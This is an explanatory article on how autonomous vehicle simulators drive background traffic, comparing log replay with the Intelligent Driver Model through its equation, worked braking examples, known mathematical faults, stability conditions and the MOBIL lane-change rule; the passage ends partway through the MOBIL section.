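# The Intelligent Driver Model and log replay as background traffic in autonomous vehicle simulation

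## Who drives the other cars in a simulated test

Background traffic in an autonomous vehicle simulation consists of background agents, which are all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians other than the vehicle under test. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle, and the software that chooses its path and speed the planner. Simulators most commonly move background agents in one of two ways. Log replay moves them along the paths that real road users took in a recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. The other method gives each car a rule, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an equation from 2000 that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds.

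Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, found that popular simulators still typically use simple rules or replayed trajectories. Tests often include both. For example, *CaRL* (2025), a paper on training planners by trial and error, scores each planner twice on the public benchmark nuPlan, once under log replay and once among cars that follow the IDM. Both methods are substitutes for the people an autonomous vehicle would meet on a real road, so how much a simulated test can show about safety depends on how good the substitutes are, and in which respects.

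### Why developers test in simulation

Serious crashes are rare, so it takes a lot of road testing to show that a vehicle is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how much. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure, then n miles without one give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the vehicle is at least that reliable, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches the human rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the vehicle's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

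Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is enough to compare its rates for many kinds of crash with those of human drivers, but the evidence comes after the cars are on the road. The company calls it retrospective validation and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. The evidence also applies to the software that drove those miles, and developers keep changing the software.

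Developers can use a simulator to test a new version of the driving software in old situations before release. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes how Waymo automatically simulates millions of miles with new release candidates. A simulator can also repeat a situation exactly. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *SimNet* that no car meets exactly the same situation twice on the road, so developers cannot directly compare two versions there. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) holds that neither simulation nor road driving is sufficient alone.

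### What a log contains

A log is a recording of real traffic, usually made by a car with cameras and laser scanners. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that starts from more than 100,000 such recordings, each nine seconds long and sampled ten times a second. Every sample holds the position, heading, velocity and box-shaped outline of each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, along with the colour of the traffic lights. A map supplies the road and lane boundaries. The log also includes the car that made the recording, tracked in the same way as the other vehicles.

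These tracks are estimates. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, set out to release 1,500 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, labelled by software. Because this software runs after the drive, it can use later frames to work out where a car was at an earlier moment, which onboard software cannot do. The result is a good record of where everyone went, but it doesn't show what a driver was paying attention to or what that driver would have done if the car in front had behaved differently.

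### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test the ego vehicle never leaves its recorded path. At each moment the planner receives the recorded situation and proposes a trajectory, which the simulator compares with what the human driver did but does not carry out. This takes little computation, and the background agents pose no problem because they are all where they really were. But Caesar and colleagues note that a driver can often merge now or a little later with equal justification, and a score based on distance from the recording penalises whichever option the recorded driver did not take. Small errors also cannot build up, because the next situation again comes from the log.

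In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle moves according to the plan, and the planner must continue from wherever the vehicle ends up. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, found that planners trained on human driving excelled in open loop but struggled in closed loop, where a scene can develop into one that the training data doesn't contain.

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle may go somewhere the recorded car never was, so the test designer has to decide how the other cars will move. Caesar and colleagues separate two versions of the closed-loop task. In the non-reactive version, the other road users follow their recorded trajectories regardless of the ego vehicle. In the reactive version, a model controls them, and their motion depends on what the ego vehicle does.

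### Log replay step by step

Simulators differ in detail, but with recordings of the kind Waymax uses, a replay test runs as follows.

1. The simulator loads one scenario, with its map, its traffic lights and the track of every road user.
2. It sets up the scene from the first second of the recording, which gives the planner a short history.
3. It hands the ego vehicle to the planner. The planner returns an action, for example an acceleration and a steering curvature, and a simple vehicle model computes where the ego vehicle will be a tenth of a second later.
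4. It moves every background agent to the position that the log holds for that same instant.
5. It checks the new scene for collisions and other faults, then goes back to the planner for the next action. After 80 such steps the recording runs out.

Waymax registers a collision when two outlines overlap as seen from above. The fourth step does not refer to the ego vehicle, so a replayed car that runs into it will pass straight through unless the simulator ends the run.

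*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how log replay can produce a simulated collision. A Waymo car with another vehicle behind it detects a pedestrian near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The human operator judges that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. Engineers later simulate the event without the takeover and find that the software would have slowed the car considerably. The following car does not slow in the replay because it did not slow on the road, and it eventually overlaps with the simulated car.

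Even gentle braking can cause a collision with a replayed car. As an invented example, suppose the simulated car and a replayed car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second. The simulated car then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so after t seconds it is t² metres behind where the recorded car was. The replayed car hits it after about 4.5 seconds, at a closing speed of roughly 9 metres per second, and the test records a rear-end collision. A real driver would have had most of those 4.5 seconds to respond.

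When such an overlap occurs, Waymo runs a second simulation that replaces the follower's recorded motion with a model of human collision avoidance, which has a response time and limits on braking and swerving. Many research benchmarks instead count the collision or try to discount it with rules about fault.

Bergamini and colleagues call the problem simulation drift. Ransiek, Reis and Sax (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation*, observe that replay makes other drivers look more aggressive than they are, because they never give way. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the recorded car merge, the same gap opens for any ego vehicle, even one that no real driver would have let in. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, found that replay inflated the collision rate but undercounted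 the collisions that the ego vehicle caused.

### The formal difference

The distinction fits in two lines of notation, adapted here from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*. Let eₜ be the state of the ego vehicle at step t, aₜ the states of all background agents, M the map, and hₜ everything that has happened in the scene up to step t, including the positions the ego vehicle has actually reached. The planner p and the traffic model q then compute the next states:

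eₜ₊₁ = p(M, hₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = q(M, hₜ)

Under log replay the second line becomes aₜ₊₁ = Lₜ₊₁, where Lₜ₊₁ is the recorded state of the agents at that instant, so the agents' states no longer depend on the history hₜ. Braking by the ego vehicle therefore changes only its own position, whereas in reactive traffic it would enter hₜ and could affect what every other car does from then on.

Replay is exact while the ego vehicle repeats the log, because the recorded motion of the other drivers is their real response to that behaviour. Once the ego vehicle departs from the log, the test requires what those drivers would have done instead, which the log does not record. How much this matters depends on the scene. A driver across a central barrier would probably have driven the same way regardless, while one ten metres behind would not. Replay gives no indication of when the recording has stopped applying,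 and the ego vehicle tends to drift further from it as the run goes on.

Some researchers choose replay anyway. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive agents in training but replay in testing, on the ground that with reactive agents the test results would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the ego vehicle's performance. Replay does give every planner identical traffic, and a poor traffic model can ruin a comparison. But replay introduces another confounder, because a planner that departs from the log for a good reason may be penalised for collisions that a real driver in the other car would have avoided.

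*DriveMLP* (2026) relies on replay in training, where its reward depends on the distance between the ego vehicle and the recorded expert path. If the other cars responded to the ego vehicle, that path would no longer be a valid guide to what an expert would do. Replay keeps the expert's path consistent with the surrounding traffic, but the traffic does not adjust when the ego vehicle leaves that path.

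### The naturalistic prior

A naturalistic prior is an assumption, explicit or built into the simulator, about how surrounding traffic normally behaves and how often. No simulator with traffic in it can do without one. Bergamini and colleagues write the probability of a whole driving episode, with scene states s₁ to s_T, in a form that separates its two parts:

p(s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s_T₋₁)

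The first factor measures how often each starting situation occurs, and the remaining factors describe how the scene changes from one instant to the next.

Log replay takes its starting situations from a dataset, so their frequency depends on where the recording cars drove and which scenes the curators kept. After that, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. A rule such as the basic IDM is also deterministic, but it computes the other cars' behavior from the current scene, so the same speeds and gap always produce the same braking.

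Real drivers vary more than simulated cars that follow a rule. Schwall and colleagues note that people's response times differ in identical situations, partly because attention wanders, and that these differences can determine whether a crash happens. A rule may also limit the ways a car can respond. The IDM cars in Waymax keep to their recorded path and adjust only their speed, so they can brake for an obstacle but can't swerve around it.

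The two methods are therefore likely to err in different ways. Replayed drivers give way only where they did so in the recording. According to Ransiek and colleagues, rule-based drivers tend to be too accommodating and often stop to avoid a collision. Liu, Zhao and Sun (2024) make the same criticism of IDM traffic in *Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, and add that such caution removes the high-risk encounters that a safety test most needs.

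### Resemblance, reaction and frequency

"Realistic traffic" can mean at least three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that simulated cars move as recorded cars did, that they respond sensibly when the ego vehicle does something new, or that dangerous events occur among them as often as on real roads.

Bergamini and colleagues measured resemblance and reaction separately. To measure resemblance, they kept the ego vehicle on its recorded path and measured how far the other cars strayed from theirs. Log replay necessarily had zero error, because the test compares the recording with itself. Their learned agents, driven by a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of logs, were off by an average of 2.99 metres after five seconds. To measure reaction, they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one and counted the scenes that ended without a collision. The learned agents avoided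 a collision in 97% of scenes, and log replay in none. Even among learned agents, Zhang and colleagues found models that stayed closer to the log than a rival model but reacted worse when the ego vehicle left its recorded path.

A good score for reaction is also weak evidence that danger occurs as often as it does in real traffic. Agents that never hit the stationary car would score 100%, but human drivers sometimes run into stopped cars, and a test without such drivers leaves out a real hazard. Agents that fail in 3% of scenes crash too often, since people hit fewer than three of every hundred stopped cars they come up behind.

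Crash frequency is hard to check against logs because the logs cover too few miles. At 25 miles per hour, 1,500 hours of driving covers 37,500 miles. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 37,500 miles would produce about 0.07 crashes. Counting the other vehicles in view adds some miles, but a recording large enough to show how people normally follow, merge and turn may still contain no crashes.

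## The Intelligent Driver Model: the equation and what mathematics shows about it

The IDM began as a model of traffic jams. In 2000, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to explain why congestion on German freeways takes different forms. Some jams stay fixed at a junction, some travel backwards through the traffic as a single wave of stopped cars, and others slow traffic for kilometres. Because the model tracked each car, the researchers could place virtual detectors along a simulated road and compare their readings with those from detectors on real freeways.

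Their data were one-minute averages of traffic flow and speed. They gave the simulation the traffic measured at the ends of road stretches up to 13 kilometres long, left out the data from detectors in between, and checked whether the same kind of jam formed. It did in three of the four cases they present. In the fourth, they got a similar pattern only after replacing the measured inflow with a constant one. The simulated waves moved upstream at about 15 km/h, like the real ones, but other details matched less closely. After a lane closure near Frankfurt, the simulated traffic slowed and recovered about every three minutes, while the real traffic did so about every eight.

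The simulated road had a single lane of identical cars. To imitate the lane closure, the researchers raised the time gap that drivers kept from 1.6 seconds to as much as 5 seconds. Real drivers were changing lanes at that spot, so the simulated cars reproduced the jam through different behavior. This is good evidence about traffic flow, but little evidence about whether one IDM car moves like one human driver. Later researchers tested that on recordings of individual cars.

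The IDM also fixed faults in earlier car-following models by using both the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. In some earlier models, braking was proportional to the speed difference alone, so a driver going as fast as the car ahead would not react however small the gap was. Others made speed depend only on the gap. Treiber and colleagues note that one of these, the optimal-velocity model of 1995, avoided crashes only if cars adjusted their speed within about 0.9 seconds, which implies accelerations that no ordinary car can reach.

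### The equation

Let v be the car's speed, s the gap from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and Δv the closing speed, meaning the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead. The acceleration is then

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where s\* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment:

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The 2000 paper used the following values.

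| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) |
| T | time gap to the car ahead | 1.6 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |
| s₀ | gap at standstill | 2 m |
| δ | exponent that shapes the approach to the desired speed | 4 |

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road. A stationary car pulls away at 0.73 m/s², and its acceleration falls to zero as it reaches the desired speed. With these values, it takes 45 seconds to go from 0 to 100 km/h. An average car can do that in 10 to 20 seconds, but Treiber and colleagues wanted everyday acceleration rather than the car's maximum.

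The third term represents braking. It squares the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so braking rises steeply once a car is too close. The desired gap consists of the standstill gap s₀, a distance that grows with speed, and a part that depends on the closing speed. This last part makes an IDM car slow down early for slower traffic. In *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of their textbook, Treiber and Kesting add a rule that the desired gap never falls below s₀, even when the car ahead is pulling away quickly.

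The equation has no reaction time and takes into account no vehicle except the one directly ahead. A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses radar to keep its distance, works from the same three measurements. Treiber and Kesting write that the IDM describes such a system more closely than it describes a human driver. In a simulation where the background traffic consists of IDM cars, every other driver is therefore always attentive and measures distance perfectly.

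### Three situations at 20 metres per second

On an empty road, an IDM car with the published values accelerates at 0.73 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 0.64 m/s², when it is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

Suppose first that it follows another car at the same speed. The desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.6 = 34 metres. The car settles a little further back than that, because at exactly 34 metres the brake term would more than cancel the pull towards the desired speed. Setting the acceleration to zero gives the equilibrium gap:

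sₑ = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ) = 34 / 0.933 ≈ 36 metres

The difference is small here but grows near the desired speed. At 30 m/s the desired gap is 50 metres, but the car settles at about 85. Treiber and Kesting consider this one of the model's faults, because a line of identical cars spreads out much more than real traffic does.

Now suppose the car is 30 metres behind one travelling at 15 m/s, so it is closing at 5 m/s. The closing-speed part adds 100 / 2.21, or about 45 metres, to the desired gap, making it 79 metres. The acceleration is 0.73 × (0.87 − 6.98), or about −4.5 m/s². If the car ahead keeps its speed, the follower can avoid a collision by braking at only Δv²/(2s) = 25/60, or about 0.4 m/s². The IDM car brakes more than ten times as hard, well beyond its comfortable deceleration.

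In the third case, another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, also at 20 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, so the time-to-collision is infinite. But the desired gap is still 34 metres, and the acceleration is 0.73 × (0.87 − 11.56), or about −7.8 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. Many human drivers would lift off the accelerator and let the gap open over several seconds.

### Over-braking after a cut-in

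When both cars travel at the same speed, the equation reduces to a simpler form, in which a_free is the acceleration the car would have on an empty road:

dv/dt = a_free × [1 − (sₑ/s)²]

At half the equilibrium gap, the car brakes at three times its free acceleration, and at a quarter of that gap, at fifteen times. Treiber and Kesting give the half-gap case as an exercise, with a car travelling at 72 km/h and a = 1 m/s². The car brakes at 2.81 m/s² under the IDM and at 0.93 m/s² under the older Gipps model.

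Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, trace the over-braking to a worst-case assumption in the brake term, which keeps the car safe even if the driver ahead suddenly brakes as hard as possible to a standstill. Human drivers normally trust that this will not happen without a reason. Many follow less than one second behind the car ahead, closer than their reaction time would justify, and rarely crash. The problem seldom arose in the original single-lane model because the gap could only change gradually, but a lane change can cut the gap from 40 metres to 10 in one simulation step.

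Their remedy, known as the ACC model, adds a second and more optimistic estimate. It asks what acceleration would just avoid a crash if both cars kept their present acceleration for the next few seconds. Call this value h. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, h is −Δv²/(2s) when the follower is closing and zero otherwise. If the original IDM acceleration, i, is no lower than h, the car uses i. If i is lower, it uses a blend of the two:

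acceleration = (1 − c) × i + c × [h + b × tanh((i − h)/b)]

Tanh never goes below −1, so the expression in square brackets is at most b below the optimistic estimate. The constant c, which the paper calls a coolness factor, is 0.99. The remaining 1% of the weight goes to the IDM value, which makes the car brake somewhat harder at very small gaps, where relying on the optimistic estimate alone would be reckless.

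With the 2000 values, the cut-in at 10 metres produces braking of about 1.7 m/s² instead of 7.8, and the slower car 30 metres ahead produces about 2.1 m/s² instead of 4.5. The full formula also includes the leader's acceleration, so the follower responds when the car ahead starts to brake, much as a person responds to brake lights.

Kesting and colleagues simulated two cut-ins, with somewhat different parameters. In the milder one, a car merged 10 metres ahead at the same speed of 80 km/h. The IDM car braked at up to 8 m/s², the hardest braking they thought physically possible, while the ACC car stayed within 2 m/s². Both lost about the same amount of speed. In the more dangerous one, a car doing 80 km/h merged 10 metres ahead of one doing 110 km/h. Both models began with near-maximum braking, but the ACC car soon eased off and came within 4 metres of the other car, compared with 5.5 metres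 for the IDM car. The ACC model therefore leaves a slightly smaller gap in a real emergency but brakes much more plausibly in ordinary merging. Engineers have since put a version of it into test cars.

The choice between the original IDM and the ACC variant matters in a driving test whenever the ego vehicle changes lanes. If it merges closely in front of an original IDM car, that car will brake violently and the simulator will probably record no collision. Under a score that penalises forcing others to brake hard, the merge would count as dangerous. If the car behind used the ACC variant, the same merge could count as ordinary driving.

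A lower speed limit can cause a similar overreaction. If a car travels at 80 km/h and its desired speed drops to 50 km/h, the term (v/v₀)⁴ rises to about 6.6, and the car brakes at about 4 m/s² even on an empty road. Treiber and Kesting's Improved IDM limits braking in this case to the comfortable value b. It also makes the equilibrium gap equal to s₀ + vT at speeds below the desired speed.

### Approaching a standing obstacle

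The "intelligent" part of the model's name refers to how it brakes for something stationary, such as the end of a queue or a red light, which simulators represent as a parked car of zero length. Here Δv equals v. At high speed the closing-speed part dominates the desired gap, so s\* is roughly v²/(2√(ab)). Putting this into the brake term gives

deceleration ≈ a × (s\*/s)² = v⁴/(4bs²)

A car that brakes steadily from speed v and stops just short of an obstacle at distance s needs a deceleration of r = v²/(2s). The expression above is therefore equal to

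deceleration ≈ r²/b

If the required deceleration r is smaller than the comfortable value b, the car brakes less than it needs to, and r rises as the obstacle gets closer. If r is greater than b, the car brakes more than it needs to, and r falls. At 20 m/s and 240 metres from a parked car, r is 0.83 m/s² and the rule gives only 0.4. At 60 metres r is 3.3 and the rule gives 6.7. Differentiating r over time, with the gap shrinking at speed v and the speed falling at r²/b, gives

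dr/dt = (vr/(sb)) × (b − r)

The right-hand side is positive when r is below b and negative when r is above b, so the required deceleration always moves towards the comfortable one. The full equation includes the terms neglected here, which usually make the car somewhat more cautious, and the car eases off the brake just before it stops.

Lowering the "comfortable deceleration" b makes a driver brake earlier and, when surprised, harder. Treiber and Kesting simulate a car at 54 km/h when a light 60 metres ahead turns red, so that r is 1.9 m/s². A driver with b = 1 m/s² treats this as an emergency and at first brakes much harder than necessary, while a driver with b = 4 m/s² brakes gently at first and more firmly later.

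This behaviour depends on the square in the brake term. Treiber and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 1 or less, the car would no longer overcompensate in an emergency and would collide.

### What "collision-free" means

Treiber and colleagues call the model accident-free, and many later users repeat the description. The mathematical reason is that the brake term has the gap in its denominator. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the deceleration grows without limit, so the car loses its excess speed before it can touch the one ahead. In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) prove that the gap stays above zero for as long as the equation has a solution, provided the cars start with a gap between them and the leader never reverses.

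The proof places no limit on how hard the follower can brake, but real brakes have one. For example, if an obstacle appears 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car must brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, which Treiber and Kesting give as roughly the best a car can do on a dry road with good grip. The IDM, with the published values, calls for about 84 m/s². A simulator that applies this value will show the car stopping safely, while one that limits braking to 6 m/s², a typical value for a wet road, will show it hitting the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

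The guarantee also depends on the simulated driver having no reaction time. Kesting and colleagues note that the model stays safe even when the time gap T is zero, because the driver responds immediately. Treiber and Kesting add that the guarantee can fail with very unrealistic parameters in particular circumstances. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in their research review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, describe the model as collision-free within physical braking limits.

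Some researchers choose the IDM because of this property. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses it to drive other vehicles in a simulation, partly because it "theoretically guarantees collision-free behavior". The paper lists a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² among its parameters. If the simulator enforces this limit, the guarantee no longer covers every situation.

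Zhou and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same property. They recommend the IDM for developing driver assistance systems, where the aim is to avoid collisions, but consider it and any other car-following model that is safe by design unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. They give this point only one sentence, but the logic is sound, because a simulation cannot show how often crashes happen if its drivers cannot make the mistakes that cause them. Treiber and Kesting similarly write in a footnote that traffic-flow models describe normal conditions, while accidents almost always come from exceptional mistakes outside the models' scope.

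The objection needs some refinement when the vehicle under test has its own planner, because the planner can still drive into an IDM car, and the test will record the collision. The risk of being hit from behind, however, largely disappears. If an IDM car with the published values replaces the replayed follower in the earlier braking example, it starts to slow immediately, since the 20-metre gap is already less than its equilibrium gap of about 27 metres. It never brakes much harder than 2 m/s², and it stops about 2 metres short of the car in front. In this example, replay makes the collision certain and the IDM rules it out, so neither gives the probability that a human driver would have hit the car in front.

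### Cars that reverse, and speeds without limit

The equation also has a fault at very low speeds. Suppose a car is standing still behind another at a gap s smaller than the standstill gap s₀. With v = 0 the equation becomes

dv/dt = a × [1 − (s₀/s)²]

and the right-hand side is negative. Albeaik and colleagues give an example with a = 1 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres and a gap of 1.5 metres. The acceleration is about −0.78 m/s², and the stationary car begins to drive backwards to recover its preferred distance. It does so even though the car in front is pulling away. A human driver would simply wait.

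One of Treiber and Kesting's requirements for a car-following model is that a stopped car too close to the car ahead must stay where it is. The unmodified IDM formula breaks this requirement.

If the same pair of cars starts 1 metre apart, the follower reverses faster and faster, and its speed reaches minus infinity after about 1.06 seconds, though it travels only a finite distance. At that point the equation has no solution, and a computer program that solves it accurately will fail or return meaningless numbers. The free-road term, (v/v₀)⁴, causes this. It is meant to hold a car back as it nears its desired speed, v₀, but a fourth power is positive for negative speeds too. Once the car is reversing faster than v₀, the term accelerates it further backwards, and this acceleration grows much faster than the speed.

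The proof of this second result covers only desired speeds below s₀/(1.01T), which is about 1.2 m/s, or walking pace, with the published values of s₀ and T. The example uses a desired speed of 1 m/s, and neither it nor the proof shows that the equation breaks down in this way for a car with a desired speed of 120 km/h. The reversing fault, by contrast, affects any stationary IDM car that is too close to the one ahead, whatever its desired speed.

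Cars on a single lane rarely get into such a position, since an IDM car that approaches a queue normally aims to stop s₀ behind it. The equation does not cover lane changes or merges from a ramp, however, and after one of these the car behind suddenly has a new leader and only whatever gap remains. Albeaik and colleagues warn that this may happen often in simulations that include such manoeuvres. A simulator that takes its starting positions from a recording can create the same state without a lane change, because some people stop less than 2 metres from the car in front.

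The first part of *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025), a two-part mathematical study, finds that the IDM generally keeps to its minimum spacing, but that earlier work had not fully addressed some important limitations. The second part proposes a replacement and proves that acceleration and braking stay within set limits and that speed never becomes negative, in both normal driving and comfortable braking. The proofs do not cover emergency braking, where it is hardest to limit deceleration and still guarantee that no crash occurs.

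### What simulators do about it

Most programs prevent these failures by clipping, which means replacing any value outside an allowed range with the nearest allowed one. Albeaik and colleagues name SUMO and Aimsun, two widely used traffic simulators, as examples. They object that the clipped simulation may no longer match the original model, so results proved for the equation may not hold for the program. How much this matters depends on which quantity the program clips.

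Clipping the speed at zero does little harm if the programmer does it properly. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a set of notes for an online traffic simulation, gives the usual method. The program calculates the acceleration, holds it constant for a step of less than half a second, and computes the new speed. If the new speed would be negative, the program sets it to zero and places the car where it would have stopped. Even an ordinary stop at a red light needs this rule, because the car almost always stops partway through a step.

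Albeaik and colleagues analyse a closely related rule, which sets the acceleration to zero whenever a car is stationary and closer than s₀ to the one ahead. They prove that the equation then has exactly one solution over any period, provided the leader stops a finite number of times. Speeds never become negative, and the earlier result about the minimum gap still holds.

If a careless implementation freezes the car's position but lets its stored speed fall below zero, the car starts late because that speed must first climb back to zero. In simulations of this error, the gap to the leader grew from 2 metres at standstill to about 8.5 metres by the time both cars were moving. In a driving test, such a car would leave an inviting gap in the queue that most drivers would have closed.

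Another of their repairs multiplies the brake term by a factor that shrinks to zero as the car stops. This also prevents reversing and lets the car set off promptly, but the modeller has to choose the shape of the factor. The accompanying proof also assumes that the leader never stops completely, which limits its use for city traffic.

Limiting the braking keeps every number finite, and real vehicles do have such a limit, but it has a more serious consequence, because IDM cars can then collide. Albeaik and colleagues give an example in which a follower moving at 5 m/s starts 1.5 metres behind a stationary car, with its braking limited to 1 m/s². The follower brakes the whole time and still passes through the car in front, because the equation does not model contact. A simulator with a braking limit therefore needs a separate collision check.

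IDM cars in such a simulator can crash, but only when a collision has become physically unavoidable. A collision rate from this traffic therefore counts only crashes that a perfectly attentive driver could no longer avoid.

### Stability and stop-and-go waves

A line of cars is stable if a small disturbance fades as it passes from each car to the one behind. If it grows instead, one driver's brief tap on the brake can bring traffic to a halt a long way back. For a line of identical cars, let f_s, f_v and f_Δ be the rates at which the acceleration changes with the gap, the car's own speed and the closing speed. Slow disturbances die out if

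f_v² + 2f_v f_Δ ≥ 2f_s

At crawling speed the IDM makes this simple. The effect of closing speed, f_Δ, vanishes, because v multiplies it in the formula, and the gap approaches s₀. This leaves f_v = −2aT/s₀ and f_s = 2a/s₀. Substituting these gives the condition that Zhou and colleagues report for low speeds:

a ≥ s₀/T²

With the published values of s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.6 seconds, the threshold is 0.78 m/s², and the published a is just below it at 0.73 m/s². Treiber and colleagues also found in their analysis that congested traffic was always unstable to small disturbances at these values. This suited them because they wanted the model to produce the waves seen on real freeways.

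Zhou and colleagues say that a maximum acceleration above 1.5 m/s² makes the model stable for nearly all plausible choices of the other parameters. But their low-speed formula requires at least 2 m/s² for stability with the values used in Treiber and Kesting's textbook, a time gap of 1 second and a standstill gap of 2 metres.

Published sets of "typical" parameters produce very different drivers. The table below applies the original equation to four sets, all with a desired speed of 120 km/h, a standstill gap of 2 metres and an exponent of 4. The braking column shows the braking in the earlier cut-in, with both cars at 20 m/s and 10 metres apart, before any limit is applied.

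| Parameter set | T | a | Least a for low-speed stability | Braking after the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treiber and colleagues | 1.6 s | 0.73 m/s² | 0.78 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |
| Kesting and colleagues | 1.5 s | 1.4 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² | 13.1 m/s² |
| Treiber and Kesting, highway | 1.0 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, cars | 1.5 s | 0.3 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |

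Only the second set meets the stability condition, but it also brakes hardest after the cut-in, harder than any ordinary car could. The parameter a multiplies both the free-road term and the brake term, so raising it to damp the waves worsens the overreaction to a cut-in. Kesting and colleagues used the second set with their ACC variant, which removes most of the overreaction. The last set's very low acceleration is deliberate, because the online simulation is meant to show stop-and-go traffic forming.

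Instability matters most in long simulations with many cars in a row, where a disturbance has time to grow. It is barely noticeable in a nine-second test with two or three cars behind the ego vehicle. But the braking after a cut-in appears in the first tenth of a second, and it varies by a factor of almost five across these four parameter sets. A test report therefore omits much of what determined the other cars' behavior if it states only that they "followed the IDM".

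## How simulators build traffic from recordings and rules

The IDM computes only the acceleration of a car behind a known leader in a single lane. It has no map, steering, traffic lights or right-of-way rules for junctions. A simulator that uses it for city traffic has to add all of these, and they can affect a background car's behaviour as much as the equation does.

### From one lane to a city street

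A simulated car first needs a path. The simulator can take it from the recording, as Waymax does, or search the lane map for a route and keep the car on the centre line, as nuPlan does. In both cases the car stays on the path, and the IDM only sets its speed.

Next, the simulator has to identify the leader. On a single-lane road this is the next car, but in a city the nearest object is often in the adjacent lane. *Towards learning-based planning* explains that nuPlan widens the car's path into a strip as wide as the car and picks the nearest object that touches the strip.

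For a red light, the simulator uses the parked virtual car described earlier. At an amber light, the simulated driver must also decide whether to stop, and *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives a simple rule for this. The program calculates how hard the IDM would brake for the virtual car, and the driver stops only if that braking is within a safe limit. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 metres from the light when it turns amber, and the IDM would brake at 3.6 m/s². The car drives on if the limit is 2 m/s² and stops if it is 4 m/s². Steady braking at about 1.9 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, so it drives on under the lower limit only because the IDM brakes harder than necessary at first.

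The simulator also needs the colour of each traffic light at the time of the recording. nuPlan's software infers this from the recorded traffic, so if cars are crossing the junction, it assumes their light was probably green. On about 1,000 hand-labelled frames, it was right 68.7% of the time, slightly more often than a camera-based detector. Where no car was in view, the light's state stays unknown. A background car that relies on the inferred colours will sometimes have the wrong signal or none.

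Right of way is harder to model. Kesting and colleagues treat entering a priority road as another yes-or-no decision, but note that few researchers had built such decisions into traffic models. As a shortcut for merges, nuPlan stretches the outline of every other object in proportion to its speed, so the outline of a fast car approaching the merge crosses the simulated car's path before the car itself does. The simulated car then treats that car as its leader and slows down as if giving way, regardless of which car has priority.

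### The MOBIL rule for changing lanes

The best-known lane-change rule used with the IDM is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It uses the car-following model to predict each affected car's acceleration before and after a lane change. Treiber and Kesting (2010) state the rule as two conditions in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*. Let c be the car considering the change, n the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and o the car behind it in the old lane. Let a be a car's acceleration now and a′ its acceleration just after the change.

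The safety condition is that the new follower must not have to brake too hard:

a′ₙ ≥ −b_safe

The incentive condition is that the change must bring enough benefit:

(a′_c − a_c) + p × [(a′ₙ − aₙ) + (a′ₒ − aₒ)] > a_th

The first bracket is the driver's own gain. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to the two followers. At p = 0 the driver is selfish, and at p = 1 the followers' gains and losses count as much as the driver's own. The threshold a_th prevents lane changes with almost no advantage. To make drivers keep right, the modeller adds a bias to the right-hand side of the inequality for moves to the left and subtracts it for moves to the right.

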